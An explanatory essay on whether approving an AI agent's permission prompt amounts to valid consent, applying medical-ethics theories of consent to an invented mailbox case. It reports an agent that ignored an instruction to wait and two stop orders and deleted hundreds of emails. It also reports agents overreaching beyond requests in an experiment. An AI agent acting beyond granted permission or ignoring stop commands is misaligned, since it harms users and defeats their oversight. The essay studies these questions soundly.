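# Whether clicking "Allow" morally authorizes an AI agent to act

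## What happens when a user approves an agent's action

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, define AI agents as systems that combine language models with other software to call and run external tools. An agent might carry out a task using a mailbox, a browser, a folder of files or a command line. Unlike a chatbot, which can only produce a bad answer when it goes wrong, an agent may already have used its tools to email that answer to someone.

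Because tools can do harm, many agents stop at certain points and wait for the user to agree. The message they show is a permission prompt, and the user gives approval by selecting "Allow" with a click or keypress. An approval lets the program run an action it was holding back, but its moral effect is less clear. Going through someone's letters and burning half of them normally wrongs that person, but it is a favour when a friend does it at their request. Permission prompts are based on the idea that a click can make an action permissible in the same way. Whether it can, when users often haven't read the message, is a question about consent. Medical ethicists have argued over consent since the 1970s, but computer scientists came to it late. Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, observed that AI researchers used the notion without any way to represent it or reason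 about it.

### The ways a user gives permission

The narrowest permission covers one action. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, shows the user the command it is about to run, with a short description, and asks whether to proceed. In Anthropic's example, the command is `npm test`, which runs a software project's tests, and the user has four options. "Yes" allows this one command, and "No" refuses it. "Yes, and don't ask again" also allows later commands of the same form. "Yes, and switch to auto mode" changes who supervises the rest of the session, and the user will then see few prompts of any kind.

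Some permissions last longer than the action that prompted them. If a Claude Code user allows file edits for the session, the permission lasts until the session ends. If the user picks "don't ask again" for a command, the program saves a rule in a settings file and applies it in later sessions on the same project. Anthropic's browser extension offers both "Allow this action" and "Always allow actions on this site". An "always allow" is a standing permission, which the user gives once and which covers later actions that nobody has thought of yet.

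Access rights to an account are standing permissions too. Google lists the rights that an outside program may request over a Gmail mailbox, the broadest of which is "Read, compose, send, and permanently delete all your email from Gmail". Others are much narrower, such as the right only to send mail or only to see and edit labels. Google tells developers to request the broadest right only if their program has to delete messages immediately and permanently. But the developer chooses which rights to request, and the user then approves or refuses that request.

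Users can also write rules before the agent starts. Claude Code lets them sort actions into allow, ask and deny, and it checks the deny rules first, so a broad prohibition overrides a narrower permission. An employer can set such rules for its staff. Anthropic gives the example of a company that lets its model search and summarise email but not send it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tried a version for people outside the software industry, who set a rule of allow, ask or never for each of four everyday matters: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. An "ask" rule leaves the decision to a prompt when the action comes up.

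Finally, the user can leave the decision to a second model. In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate model allows or blocks actions in the user's place, looking for any that go beyond the request. Anthropic has made auto mode the default for interactive sessions, so a programmer who wants to approve most actions personally now has to choose another mode. The company's connectors for Gmail, Calendar and Drive work similarly. The user must approve each action outside auto mode. In auto mode, actions can run without approval unless a check flags them, and Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions.

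Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that their makers tended towards one of two extremes, either frequent prompts or automated reviewers that gave users little control and little view of what was happening. In its ordinary chat mode, ChatGPT required approval for every action its permission settings covered, and the researchers found no way to grant it beforehand. In agent mode, where ChatGPT operates a remote browser, they could not set any permissions for the browser.

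### An enforced prompt and an instruction to ask first

Prompts, access rights and deny rules take effect in software outside the model. Users often rely on a weaker safeguard, telling the agent in words to check with them first. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta who works on making AI systems do what people intend, did this in February 2026 with OpenClaw, an open-source agent she was running on a Mac Mini to sort her email. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she told the agent to go through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". It deleted hundreds of messages. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, she ordered it to stop twice, in different words. When that failed, she ran to the machine and killed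 the processes by hand.

Yue's explanation was that the instruction had worked for weeks on a small "toy" inbox, but the real one was too big. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, which has to hold both the user's instructions and everything the agent reads. When the window fills up, the software compresses the older contents, a step called compaction. Yue believed that compaction had lost the instruction to wait, but she was not sure this was the only cause. Before the incident she had removed instructions to "be proactive" from the agent's files, and she acknowledged that she might have missed something.

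An instruction that exists only in the chat always carries this risk. OpenClaw's developers, in their security documentation, call guardrails written into the model's instructions "soft guidance only" and rely on tool restrictions, approval prompts and isolation for hard enforcement. By default, though, commands on the user's own machine run without an approval prompt, which the developers call intentional. Anthropic says the rules in Claude Code are "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model". What a user types in the conversation affects what the model attempts but doesn't change what the program permits. Auto mode is a partial exception, since its automated reviewer will block an action that the user has ruled out in conversation. But compaction can remove the message that ruled it out, and Anthropic advises a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee. Yan opens with Yue's case to show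 that an instruction in plain language is not necessarily an enforced limit.

Although Yue's words failed to stop the agent, they clearly withheld permission for the deletions. An enforced prompt does block an action until the user clicks, but the click may not amount to permission.

### An invented case: Dana's mailbox

Suppose a user named Dana asks an agent to tidy her mailbox, which she has let fill up for years. The agent requests permission to "read, send and delete mail", and Dana clicks "Allow" within two seconds. The agent permanently deletes 4,000 messages, including correspondence she was keeping as evidence in a dispute with her landlord. It also emails a contractor from her address to cancel a job.

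The wording is plausible, given what Google's real prompt says. Nothing in the story malfunctions. No instruction gets lost, the agent waits for Dana's answer, and it then only reads, sends or deletes mail. If Dana did not authorize the result, the reason must be what she knew and meant when she clicked, or how much those five words can authorize.

### What consent does and what it requires

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, one person consents to another's doing something to them, under a certain description of what will be done. In medicine, consent mainly serves to make an intervention legitimate. Without it, a doctor may not operate on a competent adult, even if the operation would help and every colleague recommends it. Singh describes consent as the difference between borrowing and stealing. He also uses the phrase "moral magic", from the legal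 philosophers Larry Alexander and Heidi Hurd, because a few words or a nod can turn a wrong into something permissible.

Consent is valid, meaning that it waives a person's right against an act, only if that person is competent to decide, decides voluntarily, and has adequate information.

Dana easily passes the test of competence. Voluntariness is a little less clear, because she had to grant all three powers or none. Singh notes that people accept whatever terms software presents, partly because the terms are complicated and partly because they can't negotiate. Still, Dana could have refused and deleted her old newsletters by hand, which would have been tedious but put little pressure on her to agree.

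The information condition is the hard one to meet. The usual medical standard requires the doctor to disclose the relevant facts and the patient to understand them. Dana received a true but sparse disclosure, which did not mention how many messages would be deleted or that they would be unrecoverable. She presumably knew what "delete" means, but she did not connect the word with her landlord. Singh's criteria also include attention, meaning that the consenting person actually exercises her mental faculties, and two seconds gave Dana little time to do that.

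The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a patient much like Dana, who could follow a simple explanation with some effort but does not bother. Philosophers disagree about whether the physician is to blame for the patient's uninformed choice. One view is that people are owed a fair opportunity to choose well, and that this patient had one. But intuitively, a doctor who notices the misunderstanding has reason to explain again. Dana's case is more complicated because her agent had no obvious way to notice her misunderstanding.

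Refusing seems to require less understanding than agreeing does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a patient's "no" to a bodily intervention often binds the doctor even when the patient lacks the information to give a valid "yes". If something similar holds for private correspondence, and there seems to be no reason it would not, then Yue did not need to understand compaction for her "don't" to count. Dana, however, may well have needed to understand more than she did for her "yes" to count.

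If Dana has a complaint, it can be against the company that built the agent and chose what to request in its prompt, so none of this assumes that software can wrong someone.

### Three effects of an approval

When a user approves an agent's action, the approval may waive the user's own right to complain about it. It may also let the agent act in the user's name towards other people, and it may shift responsibility for the outcome to the user. Ordinary talk of "authorizing" an agent doesn't distinguish these effects, and neither does most software.

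The waiver concerns only Dana and whoever runs the agent. If her click was valid consent to the reading of her mail, she cannot later complain of snooping. Acting in her name concerns the people the agent deals with. When someone in a shared work channel lets Claude use their connected accounts, Anthropic has the model work with that person's permissions and records its actions under that person's name. To a contractor, an email from Dana's address cancelling a job appears to come from Dana. Responsibility concerns who must answer for the loss, make amends or bear the damage. After Yue's mishap, Ahmed (2026) asked in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* whether the user, the developer or a lack of regulation was at fault, and reported the researcher Kate Crawford's complaint that technology companies escape blame by pointing to the algorithm. If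 the user's approval is on record, companies could blame the user instead.

Each effect can occur without the others. An agent that empties a spam folder with the owner's agreement relies on a waiver but doesn't act in anyone's name. A surgical patient who consents to an operation gives up any complaint about the incision, but the surgeon is still responsible for a careless cut. Even if Dana's click was not valid consent and she has a good complaint against the agent's makers, the contractor who reads the cancellation and takes other work has acted reasonably and may be entitled to treat the job as cancelled.

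Yue's case shows that a user can be responsible without having waived any right. She called the incident a "rookie mistake" and blamed her own overconfidence, although she had expressly forbidden what the agent did. She may have been speaking graciously more than giving a considered judgment, but her view is consistent, because a person can be careless in handing over access without having permitted what followed.

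Singh takes from Alexander a distinction between wrongdoing and culpability, which explains why blame depends on more than whether someone consented. An actor does wrong by causing harm by acting without the real consent of someone whose consent was necessary, and is culpable if they act without believing that the consent exists. A company that writes an honest prompt and sincerely takes a click for agreement might therefore wrong Dana without being culpable. Whether its belief was reasonable is a separate question that depends on what the company knows about how people click.

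### How delegation differs from surgery

The conditions of consent developed around cases in which a doctor proposes a specific procedure for a specific patient. Delegating to an agent is different, first because it involves so many actions. Yan's experiment put participants in charge of an assistant for a simulated day of 18 actions involving email, travel and errands. Eleven were needed for the stated goals. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass and reading recent bank transactions. A user could in principle approve each action individually, but Yan expects people faced with that many prompts to rubber-stamp them.

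The agent also chooses its actions after the user clicks. It decides each step in light of the previous one, and it can find new tools while it works. Many agents connect to outside services through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol, and Yan notes that no central authority checks whether a tool's name and description fully convey what the tool does. So when Dana clicked, there was no list of the agent's future actions that even a more carefully written prompt could have shown her. She had only the description, "read, send and delete mail", and her own request to tidy up. The scope of her approval, meaning the set of actions it covers, has to come from those two things, and they don't cover the same actions. Cancelling a contractor's job by email counts as sending mail, but few people would call it tidying.

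An operation mainly affects the patient, who can waive their own rights, but an agent's action may also affect people other than the user. Singh imagines an agent that posts a picture of its user, Alice, with her friends. Alice can consent only for herself, so her friends would have to agree too. Ideally, Singh argues, anyone whom an act may harm should consent to it. The contractor in Dana's story lost a job and never saw a prompt. He may have no complaint, since customers do cancel, but if he has one, Dana's click could not have waived it.

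The comparison with surgery can also make the requirements for approval seem too strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy limits the strict requirement to substantial interventions, and much of what an agent does in a mailbox is trivial or easy to undo. Users would not want to fill in a consent form each time an agent archived a newsletter. But Dana's prompt did not distinguish minor actions from serious ones, so the click that let the agent delete old advertisements also let it destroy her evidence against the landlord.

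## The view that an approval must be understood to count

On the most demanding view of consent, Dana's click authorized only what she substantially understood when she made it. She knew she was giving an agent some power over her mail, but not that it might permanently delete the letters about her landlord. On this view, she never gave permission for that, even though the company has a record of her click.

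The view comes from medical ethics. Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*, complained that doctors and courts had come to treat consent as a matter of telling patients things. Their complaint is supported by a 1982 poll, cited in Beauchamp and Faden (1995), *Informed Consent: II. Meaning and Elements*, in which only 26 percent of American physicians said that informed consent had something to do with a patient's permission or agreement. Health professionals sometimes spoke of "consenting the patient", meaning getting a signature on a form. On this view, disclosure matters because most patients would not otherwise understand what they are agreeing to. A doctor who needs an operation she already knows well can give informed consent without being told anything.

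### Autonomous authorization and effective consent

Faden and Beauchamp distinguish two meanings of "informed consent". In one, autonomous authorization, a patient intentionally authorizes a professional to do something, with substantial understanding and substantial freedom from control by others.

Authorizing takes more than going along with a proposal. A child who submits to a spanking from the school principal has not given permission for it, and Faden and Beauchamp think that patients often submit to doctors in much this way. A person who authorizes an act uses whatever right or power she has over the matter to give someone else the right to proceed, and takes on some responsibility for what follows. She also has to know that she is doing this, which Faden and Beauchamp discuss separately from understanding what she is authorizing. A user who clicks "Allow" to clear a box off the screen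 may not realize that she is authorizing anything. Dana probably realized that she was authorizing something, but had only a vague idea of what it was.

The other meaning is effective consent, which is whatever satisfies an institution's rules. The rules might require a signature, a witness or a day's wait. A person can authorize something autonomously and still fail to give effective consent. In one of Faden and Beauchamp's examples, a nineteen-year-old who has long thought about the possibility donates a kidney to her injured twin, in a state where nobody under twenty-one can consent to surgery. The reverse also happens. Under a North Carolina statute they describe, a signed form was valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood the information, even if the patient had not. Even if the doctor had told the patient nothing, the consent was valid if a reasonable person would have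 agreed once informed.

A permission prompt works like that statute, except that the software checks only whether someone selected "Allow", not what a reasonable person would have understood. The result is the same whether the user studied the message for ten minutes, mistook it for a cookie notice, or wasn't the person who clicked. A click can therefore be effective consent without being an autonomous authorization, and the record won't show whether it was both.

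Faden and Beauchamp accept institutional rules, since hospitals and courts need something they can check, but they argue that autonomous authorization is the moral standard for judging those rules. Other things being equal, one set of rules is better than another if it produces more autonomous authorizations, rejects fewer of them, and accepts fewer approvals that only look like them. Cost and efficiency can justify some departure from the standard, but the burden of proof is on whoever defends the departure. A permission prompt rarely stops a user who knows what she wants, so its weakness by this standard is that it accepts approvals that only look like autonomous authorizations.

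Applying this view to a mailbox goes further than the book does. Faden and Beauchamp agree that a person could autonomously authorize an appliance repair or the hiring of a human agent, but they reserve the term "informed consent" for medicine and research because of its history. Their reason for caring about understanding still seems to apply to email. If the purpose of asking Dana is to let her decide what happens to her email, a click that reflects no decision about it doesn't serve that purpose.

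### The same argument about online terms

Legal scholars made a version of this argument about websites well before AI agents existed. In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*, Solove (2012) objected that a person's consent legitimizes nearly any use of their data, even though that consent is often not meaningful. Chomanski and Lauwaert (2023) disagree with him in *Online consent*, but they treat his article as the classic statement of the case and quote the four obstacles to meaningful consent he listed. People do not read privacy policies, and if they do, they do not understand them. Those who understand them often lack the background knowledge to make an informed choice, and biases may still skew the decisions of those who have it.

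*Murky Consent* (Solove, 2024) presents evidence that people often neither read nor understand what they agree to. Florencia Marotta-Wurgler found that people almost always ignore software licence agreements, however prominently a company displays them. Omri Ben-Shahar's team showed people privacy notices of varying simplicity and found that simplifying them had essentially no effect on comprehension. Many readers also start out with false beliefs. In a Pew survey, 52 percent of respondents wrongly thought that a privacy policy guarantees that the company will keep their information confidential.

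Solove uses himself as an example of the lack of background knowledge. After more than twenty-five years of studying privacy, he cannot say with confidence whether he should use a smart doorbell. To find out, he would have to question the company's engineers, read its data-transfer contracts and check how well its safeguards work, then do the same for thousands of other companies. To illustrate bias, he imagines a shopper who can have a 10 percent discount if she lets a retailer track her browsing. She gets the discount at once, while the harm is uncertain and in the future, and people tend to underrate such harms.

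These obstacles are hard to remove together, and Solove concludes that there is "no way out". A notice that explains everything relevant is too long to read, and shortening it removes what people most need to know.

It is less clear what follows for the consent itself. Chomanski and Lauwaert point out that when critics call online consent deficient, they could mean that it is void, that it fails to give people control over their data, or that it leaves them unable to decide reasonably. If Dana's consent was void, the company had no permission to touch her mail, whereas if she merely decided badly, she may have no complaint. The demanding view implies that her consent was void for whatever she did not substantially understand. Solove himself now prefers an intermediate view he calls "murky consent". It would give a company a weak licence that regulators could find invalid, and the company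 would owe duties to the person who clicked, including a duty not to thwart her reasonable expectations.

Margaret Jane Radin, a scholar of contract law, worries about what unread terms do to the idea of agreement. According to Kim, in *Boilerplate and Consent*, Radin's book *Boilerplate* argues that the standard terms companies attach to purchases and services lead to the "normative and democratic degradation" of important rights. In *Taking Notice Seriously*, Radin observes that American courts have held people to fine print merely because they had notice of it. Kar and Radin add, in *Pseudo-Contract & Shared Meaning Analysis*, that everyone knows recipients rarely read this text and would not understand it if they did, yet many courts see no choice but to treat all of it as part of the contract. A contract is supposed to bind people because they agreed to it, so courts that enforce terms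 nobody knew about are relying on the authority of agreement where there was no agreement.

Radin did not mean to offer a general theory of consent, though. When a reviewer took such a theory to be the main point of *Boilerplate*, she replied in *Of Priors and Disconnects* that it was not, and that she was proposing to regulate some mass-market terms outside contract law. Her charge still fits an agent's permission prompt fairly well. A company that says "the user authorized this" about an act the user never considered is using "authorized" in the way she objects to.

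### What Dana would have had to understand

Dana's prompt was five words long, so she may well have read it. Solove's first obstacle, not reading, therefore hardly applies to her, but the others do.

The user did not need to understand everything for her approval to count. Beauchamp and Faden reject "full disclosure and complete understanding" as a standard nobody could meet, and "the patient signed the form" as too easy to meet. They require patients to understand material information, meaning what a reasonable patient needs to know to choose among the alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes an individual standard, which covers whatever this particular patient would find relevant to her own aims. A reasonable user may have no legal evidence in her inbox, so the landlord's letters would be material only under the individual standard. Both standards would require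 her to understand that the deletions were permanent.

Dana first had to understand the access right, which covered old correspondence she had forgotten as well as the newsletters. Even the word "delete" could mislead her. Many mail programs keep deleted messages in a trash folder for a while, and a user accustomed to that could easily take the word to mean something milder than it did here.

She also needed some idea of what an agent with these rights was likely to do when told to tidy up. It might remove thousands of messages at once, guess which ones mattered, and send emails she had not seen. Solove's point about background knowledge applies here, because the prompt conveyed none of this and Dana may never have used an agent before. The view cannot sensibly require her to have foreseen every action. Bromwich (2014), in *Understanding, interests and informed consent*, points out that people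 can consent to a trial of a new tuberculosis drug although nobody yet knows all its risks. Presumably they have to realise that there are unknown risks. Dana, likewise, would have had to realise that the agent would make choices she could not foresee and would not ask about each one.

Finally, she had to know that the deletions were irreversible. This is the clearest case of material information, because a sensible person who knew it would have acted differently. She could have saved the landlord's letters elsewhere in a few minutes, or refused permission to delete and let the agent sort messages into folders. Since she didn't know, the demanding view implies that she did not authorize the loss of her evidence. The view is still compatible with her having authorized the agent to read and archive her newsletters, which she understood well enough.

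A defender of the company might say that Dana gave a broader authorization, for the agent to use its own judgment. Faden and Beauchamp accept that a patient can, in an uncommon case, autonomously authorize a doctor to make all the decisions about treatment. But a person must also understand and intend this kind of authorization. Handing over a mailbox in this way would require at least a rough idea of how good the agent's judgment is and how much harm its mistakes could do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a related proposal, that consent stays valid when people know how poorly they understand and go ahead anyway. That might apply to a user who knowingly takes the risk, but not to Dana, who thought she understood.

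### The objection from medical trials

If valid consent requires this much understanding, a good deal of medical research lacks it. Millum and Bromwich (2021) report in *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?* that studies over several decades have found "variable and often poor" understanding among trial participants. The gaps concern central matters, such as the expected risks and the fact that a treatment is experimental. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many participants also fail to grasp that they might receive a placebo, or that the trial aims at knowledge and not necessarily at their own recovery. The resulting tendency to overrate the benefits of taking part and underrate the risks is part of what researchers call the "therapeutic misconception".

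Bromwich points out that if valid consent requires adequate understanding, these findings imply that many seemingly unproblematic trials are unethical and that researchers should stop many of those now in progress. Few people believe that. The same reasoning would presumably void much of the access people have granted to apps, including access that has never bothered them.

The philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan argued that consent to some trials is valid even if participants don't understand them. As Bromwich reports his argument, understanding matters because it lets participants protect their own interests. If an ethics committee has approved a trial, and its benefits to the participant alone outweigh its risks, then her interests are safe whether or not she understands, and her consent is valid. Bromwich replies that hardly any trials meet these conditions, because research usually needs extra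 blood draws, scans, biopsies or lumbar punctures that do nothing for the patient. In the few studies without such procedures, participants who believe they are receiving ordinary care are right, so they have no misconception to excuse.

She also argues that consent protects people's right to decide what others may do with their bodies and property, in addition to protecting their interests. This explains why refusing takes less understanding than agreeing. A patient who refuses in ignorance may miss a benefit but keeps that right intact. By the same reasoning, an agent that always acted in Dana's interest would still need her permission to read her letters.

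The best remaining answer for holders of the demanding view is that consent need only be substantially autonomous. Faden and Beauchamp deliberately ask for less than full autonomy, and they believe that many patients and research subjects already meet that standard. A participant who can't explain randomization may still know that the drug is new, that it could make her ill and that she can leave, so a poor score on a comprehension test doesn't prove that her consent was invalid. This answer works for many trials but not all, because someone who thinks that an experiment is ordinary treatment has misunderstood the main thing she is authorizing.

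The required level of understanding can also rise with the stakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a busy nurse who realises that a patient knows very little about blood draws. Intuitively, the nurse doesn't owe the patient a long explanation of the remote risks of a needle prick. Well-informed consent is needed more when an intervention is riskier or more private, or when the practitioner has a conflict of interest or works unsupervised. By this standard, people who understand only a little can still validly consent to a low-risk trial, or to an agent archiving their newsletters. Permanently deleting 4,000 messages would require much more understanding, especially if the company profits from broad access and nobody is supervising the agent.

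A sliding threshold makes the view much more plausible, but it is hard to apply to a prompt like Dana's. A surgeon knows beforehand that surgery is more serious than a blood test and can explain accordingly. Dana's single click covered both trivial and serious acts, and she would have had to know the stakes already to see that the question deserved more than two seconds. The threshold also seems to fit poorly with ordinary transactions. Bromwich remarks that she can sell a laptop without understanding what the buyer plans to do with it or whether the sale is a good deal. Perhaps the difference is that she knows she is giving up the laptop, whereas Dana did not know she was giving up her evidence.

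The boldest reply accepts the finding that participants regularly mistake an experiment for treatment, and concludes that researchers should explain trials better and check that people have understood. That people often fail to meet a standard doesn't show that the standard is wrong. Jay Katz, a critic whom Faden and Beauchamp discuss with sympathy, said that American courts had turned informed consent into a "cruel hoax" by requiring little more of doctors than a warning about risks. Beauchamp (2017), in *The Idea of a “Standard View” of Informed Consent*, still holds that autonomous authorization is the basic meaning of informed consent. He welcomes attention to its other functions, such as supporting public trust in research, but gives respect for autonomy the highest priority.

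This reply works only if better practice can produce understanding. A conversation with a doctor might, but Solove's evidence suggests that a notice on a screen usually will not. If he is right, many online approvals will fall below the standard even after reform. Faden and Beauchamp allow that an institution's rules can be morally acceptable even if they depart considerably from autonomous authorization. A hospital or a software company could therefore defend its practice by pointing to the benefits, the safeguards or the low risk. But it could not rely on the person's authorization when she did not understand, and that authorization is what companies want an approval to provide. Millum and Bromwich think the standard is mistaken, and that researchers may sometimes enrol willing participants who have not understood everything they ought to be told.

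## The view that a fairly requested approval counts even if unread

The demanding view is hardest to defend when people could have understood but chose not to try. In *Two Models of Informed Consent*, Jansen (2022) describes Ellen, a patient who signs the consent form for a routine procedure without reading it. She has had a fair chance to find out what the procedure involves but doesn't want to know. It would be odd for her to complain afterwards that she hadn't given permission, even though she signed without substantially understanding the procedure. Jansen suggests that Ellen may have given "morally transformative consent, but not informed consent".

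Philosophers have defended signatures like Ellen's on different grounds. Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer think consent can be valid if the person asking for it acted fairly. Joseph Millum and Danielle Bromwich focus on what passed between the two people. They require very little understanding from the person who agrees, but a good deal of honesty from the person who asks. Bartlomiej Chomanski and Lode Lauwaert think people have a right to choose to stay ignorant. All of them would probably accept Ellen's signature, but they disagree about Dana's click.

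### Consent as a fair transaction

Miller and Wertheimer noticed that few ethicists are willing to condemn medical trials that participants misunderstand, and took this reluctance as a sign that valid consent doesn't require substantial understanding.

*The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (Miller and Wertheimer, 2011) lists four defects of the autonomous authorization standard. The standard neglects risks and benefits. It excludes people who would like to take part and would probably benefit, or at least not be harmed. It leaves researchers unable to tell whose consent they may rely on, and it sets no reasonable limit on what they must do to make people understand.

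PRIM&R's *Informed Consent, Fair Transaction, and Fond Remembrance*, an essay from an association of research ethics professionals, describes two trials of depression treatments that illustrate Miller and Wertheimer's view. In one, researchers randomly assign patients to one of two standard treatments with similar risks and benefits. The researchers explain this clearly, but some patients still believe that a doctor will pick the better treatment for them. Miller and Wertheimer think it would be disrespectful to turn these patients away, since they agreed freely and the mistake is unlikely to leave them worse off. The other trial compares an experimental drug with a placebo. A patient who makes the same mistake there doesn't realise that she may go without treatment, and Miller and Wertheimer hold that her consent is invalid.

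Fairness therefore requires more understanding when the risk is higher. It also requires more effort from the researcher, who must always try in good faith to communicate clearly but need not test everyone's comprehension in a low-risk study. The demanding view also used a sliding threshold, but it applied to how autonomous a choice had to be. Miller and Wertheimer write, "Autonomy is not the decisive consideration in the validity of consent".

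The PRIM&R essay praises the argument but questions its conclusion. It argues that respect for people requires researchers to care whether participants know they are in a study at all, however small the risk. The same could apply to agents. Even if an agent will only archive newsletters, its user should perhaps know that she is giving mailbox access to a program that makes its own choices.

Another of Miller and Wertheimer's cases shows how much weight they put on the asker's conduct. A man asks his neighbour whether he can borrow her lawn blower. She mishears "blower" as "mower" and says yes, although she would not have lent him the blower. Miller and Wertheimer think he is justified in taking it. They consider that the important question, and think it matters little whether people describe her as having agreed.

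Millum and Bromwich (2018), in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, accept that he may take it but reply that validity still matters when the effects can be reversed. If he had asked to keep the blower, the neighbour would have cause to ask for it back once the mistake came out. Whether she was entitled to it would depend on whether the mistake was her fault and how much returning it would burden him. Similarly, if the company that runs the agent still has copies of Dana's messages, an invalid approval gives her a reason to ask for them, even if the company acted in good faith.

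Dana's approval was probably a fair transaction as far as the newsletters go. The prompt was short and true, she could easily have refused, and little was at stake. Permanent deletion is riskier, so fairness requires more. Ellen had a form she could have read, but Dana couldn't have learned from her five-word prompt that deleted messages would be gone for good, so she didn't get a fair chance to understand what she was approving. If the prompt had included a plain warning, the verdict might well be different, even if Dana had clicked just as quickly and taken in just as little. This is the sharpest contrast with the demanding view, under which the verdict would be the same with or without the warning.

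### The least a person must understand

Millum and Bromwich argue that to give valid consent, a person must understand that he is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what he is consenting to. If a doctor asks to draw a patient's blood, and he says yes because he misheard and thinks she is asking about highway traffic, he hasn't consented to anything. But on their view, a person doesn't have to understand the risks or the purpose. People lend a car for an hour, for example, without knowing what the borrower wants it for.

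Consent requires knowing what one is consenting to, but this requirement is hard to specify because any act has endless true descriptions. Drawing blood, for example, is both "doing something to someone's body" and moving a steel cylinder in a certain direction at a certain speed. Millum and Bromwich choose the relevant description by considering the purpose of consent, which is to change what one person may do to another. The person consenting must therefore understand what the other will be permitted to do. A patient who thinks "draw your blood" means sketching it has not permitted anyone to use a needle.

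They test this on a case they call Big Needle. Dr. Al-Bishi wants to take a muscle sample from Vincent's arm. She tells him this involves inserting a needle, offers to show him the equipment, and has him sign a form that describes the needle accurately. Vincent agrees without looking and keeps his head turned away until the needle goes in. He is thinking of the thin needle used for blood tests, but a muscle biopsy takes a much larger "gun needle", and he would have refused if he had known its size.

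Vincent and his doctor pictured different needles, but that alone doesn't settle whether Vincent agreed to the gun needle. If a woman texts a friend that she is waiting outside in her car, he understands the message even if he expects a red Corvette and finds a white Mini. The fact that a gun needle is a needle doesn't settle the question either, because a gramophone needle is also a needle and Vincent certainly didn't agree to that.

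What counts is what the doctor meant by "needle" in that setting and what Vincent took her to mean. Here Millum and Bromwich draw on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of how speakers convey more than their literal words, and on Jennifer Saul's refinement of it. Saul distinguishes what a speaker tries to imply from what the audience takes her to imply, and holds that a claim has been communicated when it is both. Big Needle then has three possible outcomes:

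- If Vincent took "needle" to mean any medical needle, and the doctor meant a gun needle, he consented to the gun needle, however much it surprised him.
- If he took it to mean a hypodermic needle, and she meant any medical needle, he consented to a hypodermic needle only.
- If he took it to mean a hypodermic needle and she meant a gun needle, communication failed and he consented to nothing.

In none of these cases did the doctor necessarily do wrong, provided she had no reason to suspect the mistake.

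The word "delete" in Dana's prompt played the same role as "needle" in the doctor's question. If Dana took it to cover any kind of deletion, she permitted permanent deletion, though she may have been as surprised as Vincent. If she thought it meant moving messages to a trash folder, and the company meant any kind of deletion, she permitted only the move to the trash. If she thought it meant the trash folder but the company meant only permanent deletion, she permitted no deletion at all.

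The company might object that permanence is only a consequence of deleting, like a risk of surgery. But moving someone's letters to another room and burning them are different acts, and a person could easily permit one without the other. If so, the minimal account is in one way stricter than the fair transaction model, because Dana's idea of "delete" would still differ from the company's even if an unread warning made the request fair.

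The setting also limits what a person consents to. Millum and Bromwich (2021) imagine a nurse who removes two full pints of blood and protests that the patient agreed to a blood draw. The nurse would be deliberately misreading the request. It would be a similar misreading to treat approval of "send mail", in a request to tidy a mailbox, as permission to cancel a contractor's job.

Dougherty, in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, doubts that even this much understanding is always necessary, since people seem able to consent to a surprise without knowing roughly what it will be. Dougherty is still inclined to keep the requirement but thinks the case for it is weaker than most philosophers have supposed. The example is relevant to AI agents because a user who says "sort out my inbox however you like" is asking for something close to a surprise, though Dana's request was less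 open-ended.

### Why disclosure is a separate duty

Millum and Bromwich hold that the asker must mention the risks even if the person giving approval need not understand them. Their argument for separating these two requirements is the most original part of their account.

Bromwich and Millum (2013), in *Disclosure and Consent to Medical Research Participation*, compare two researchers, each recruiting for a drug trial. One knows of two risks, describes both, and warns that there may be others. The other knows of three risks but tells her volunteer the same thing. Both volunteers understand everything they hear and come away with the same beliefs, yet only the first researcher seems to have obtained valid consent. Since the volunteers understood the same things, the difference must lie in what the second researcher did. She held back a risk she knew about, and so took control of a decision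 that belonged to someone else.

Bromwich and Millum call this fraudulent disclosure, which doesn't require an intent to cheat anyone. In 1963, researchers at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn injected live cancer cells into 22 chronically ill patients. The doctor who obtained consent for most of the injections described them as a skin test for immunity or resistance. The researchers left out the word "cancer" because they thought it would cause needless fear, but that benevolent motive doesn't make the consent valid.

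In an invented example, a researcher sends Dawn, a volunteer for an asthma study, a consent form that is as easy to read as the study's advertisement, and arranges a time to answer her questions. Dawn reads for less than two minutes, gets bored and stops. At the meeting she is too ashamed to admit this, so she says it all seems straightforward and signs. Bromwich and Millum think her consent may be perfectly valid, because the researcher concealed nothing and gave her a fair opportunity to understand.

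According to the 2021 article, an asker must disclose a fact when she knows it, has reason to think it relevant to the decision, and judges that the other person would reasonably expect to hear it. A researcher therefore has no duty to mention that a colleague has a bushy beard, even to a volunteer who turns out to be terrified of beards and would have refused had he known. But she must say that a lumbar puncture can cause a severe headache, which happens to as many as a third of patients.

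By this test, Dana can complain that the company left the word "permanently" out of the prompt, but not that it failed to warn her about the letters she needed for her dispute with the landlord. The company knew that the deletions would be irreversible and had good reason to think that users would care, and users would expect to be told. If the omission affected her decision, it undermines her approval, whatever she took "delete" to mean. But nobody at the company could have known that she kept evidence for a dispute in her mailbox. That she had forgotten the letters is, like the volunteer's fear of beards, a fact about the person being asked that the asker had no reason to consider.

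### The right not to know

Ellen didn't want the information in the form she left unread. Chomanski and Lauwaert think this matters, and they draw on medical ethics to explain why. Patients are generally thought to have a right not to know, which lets them refuse information as they could refuse treatment.

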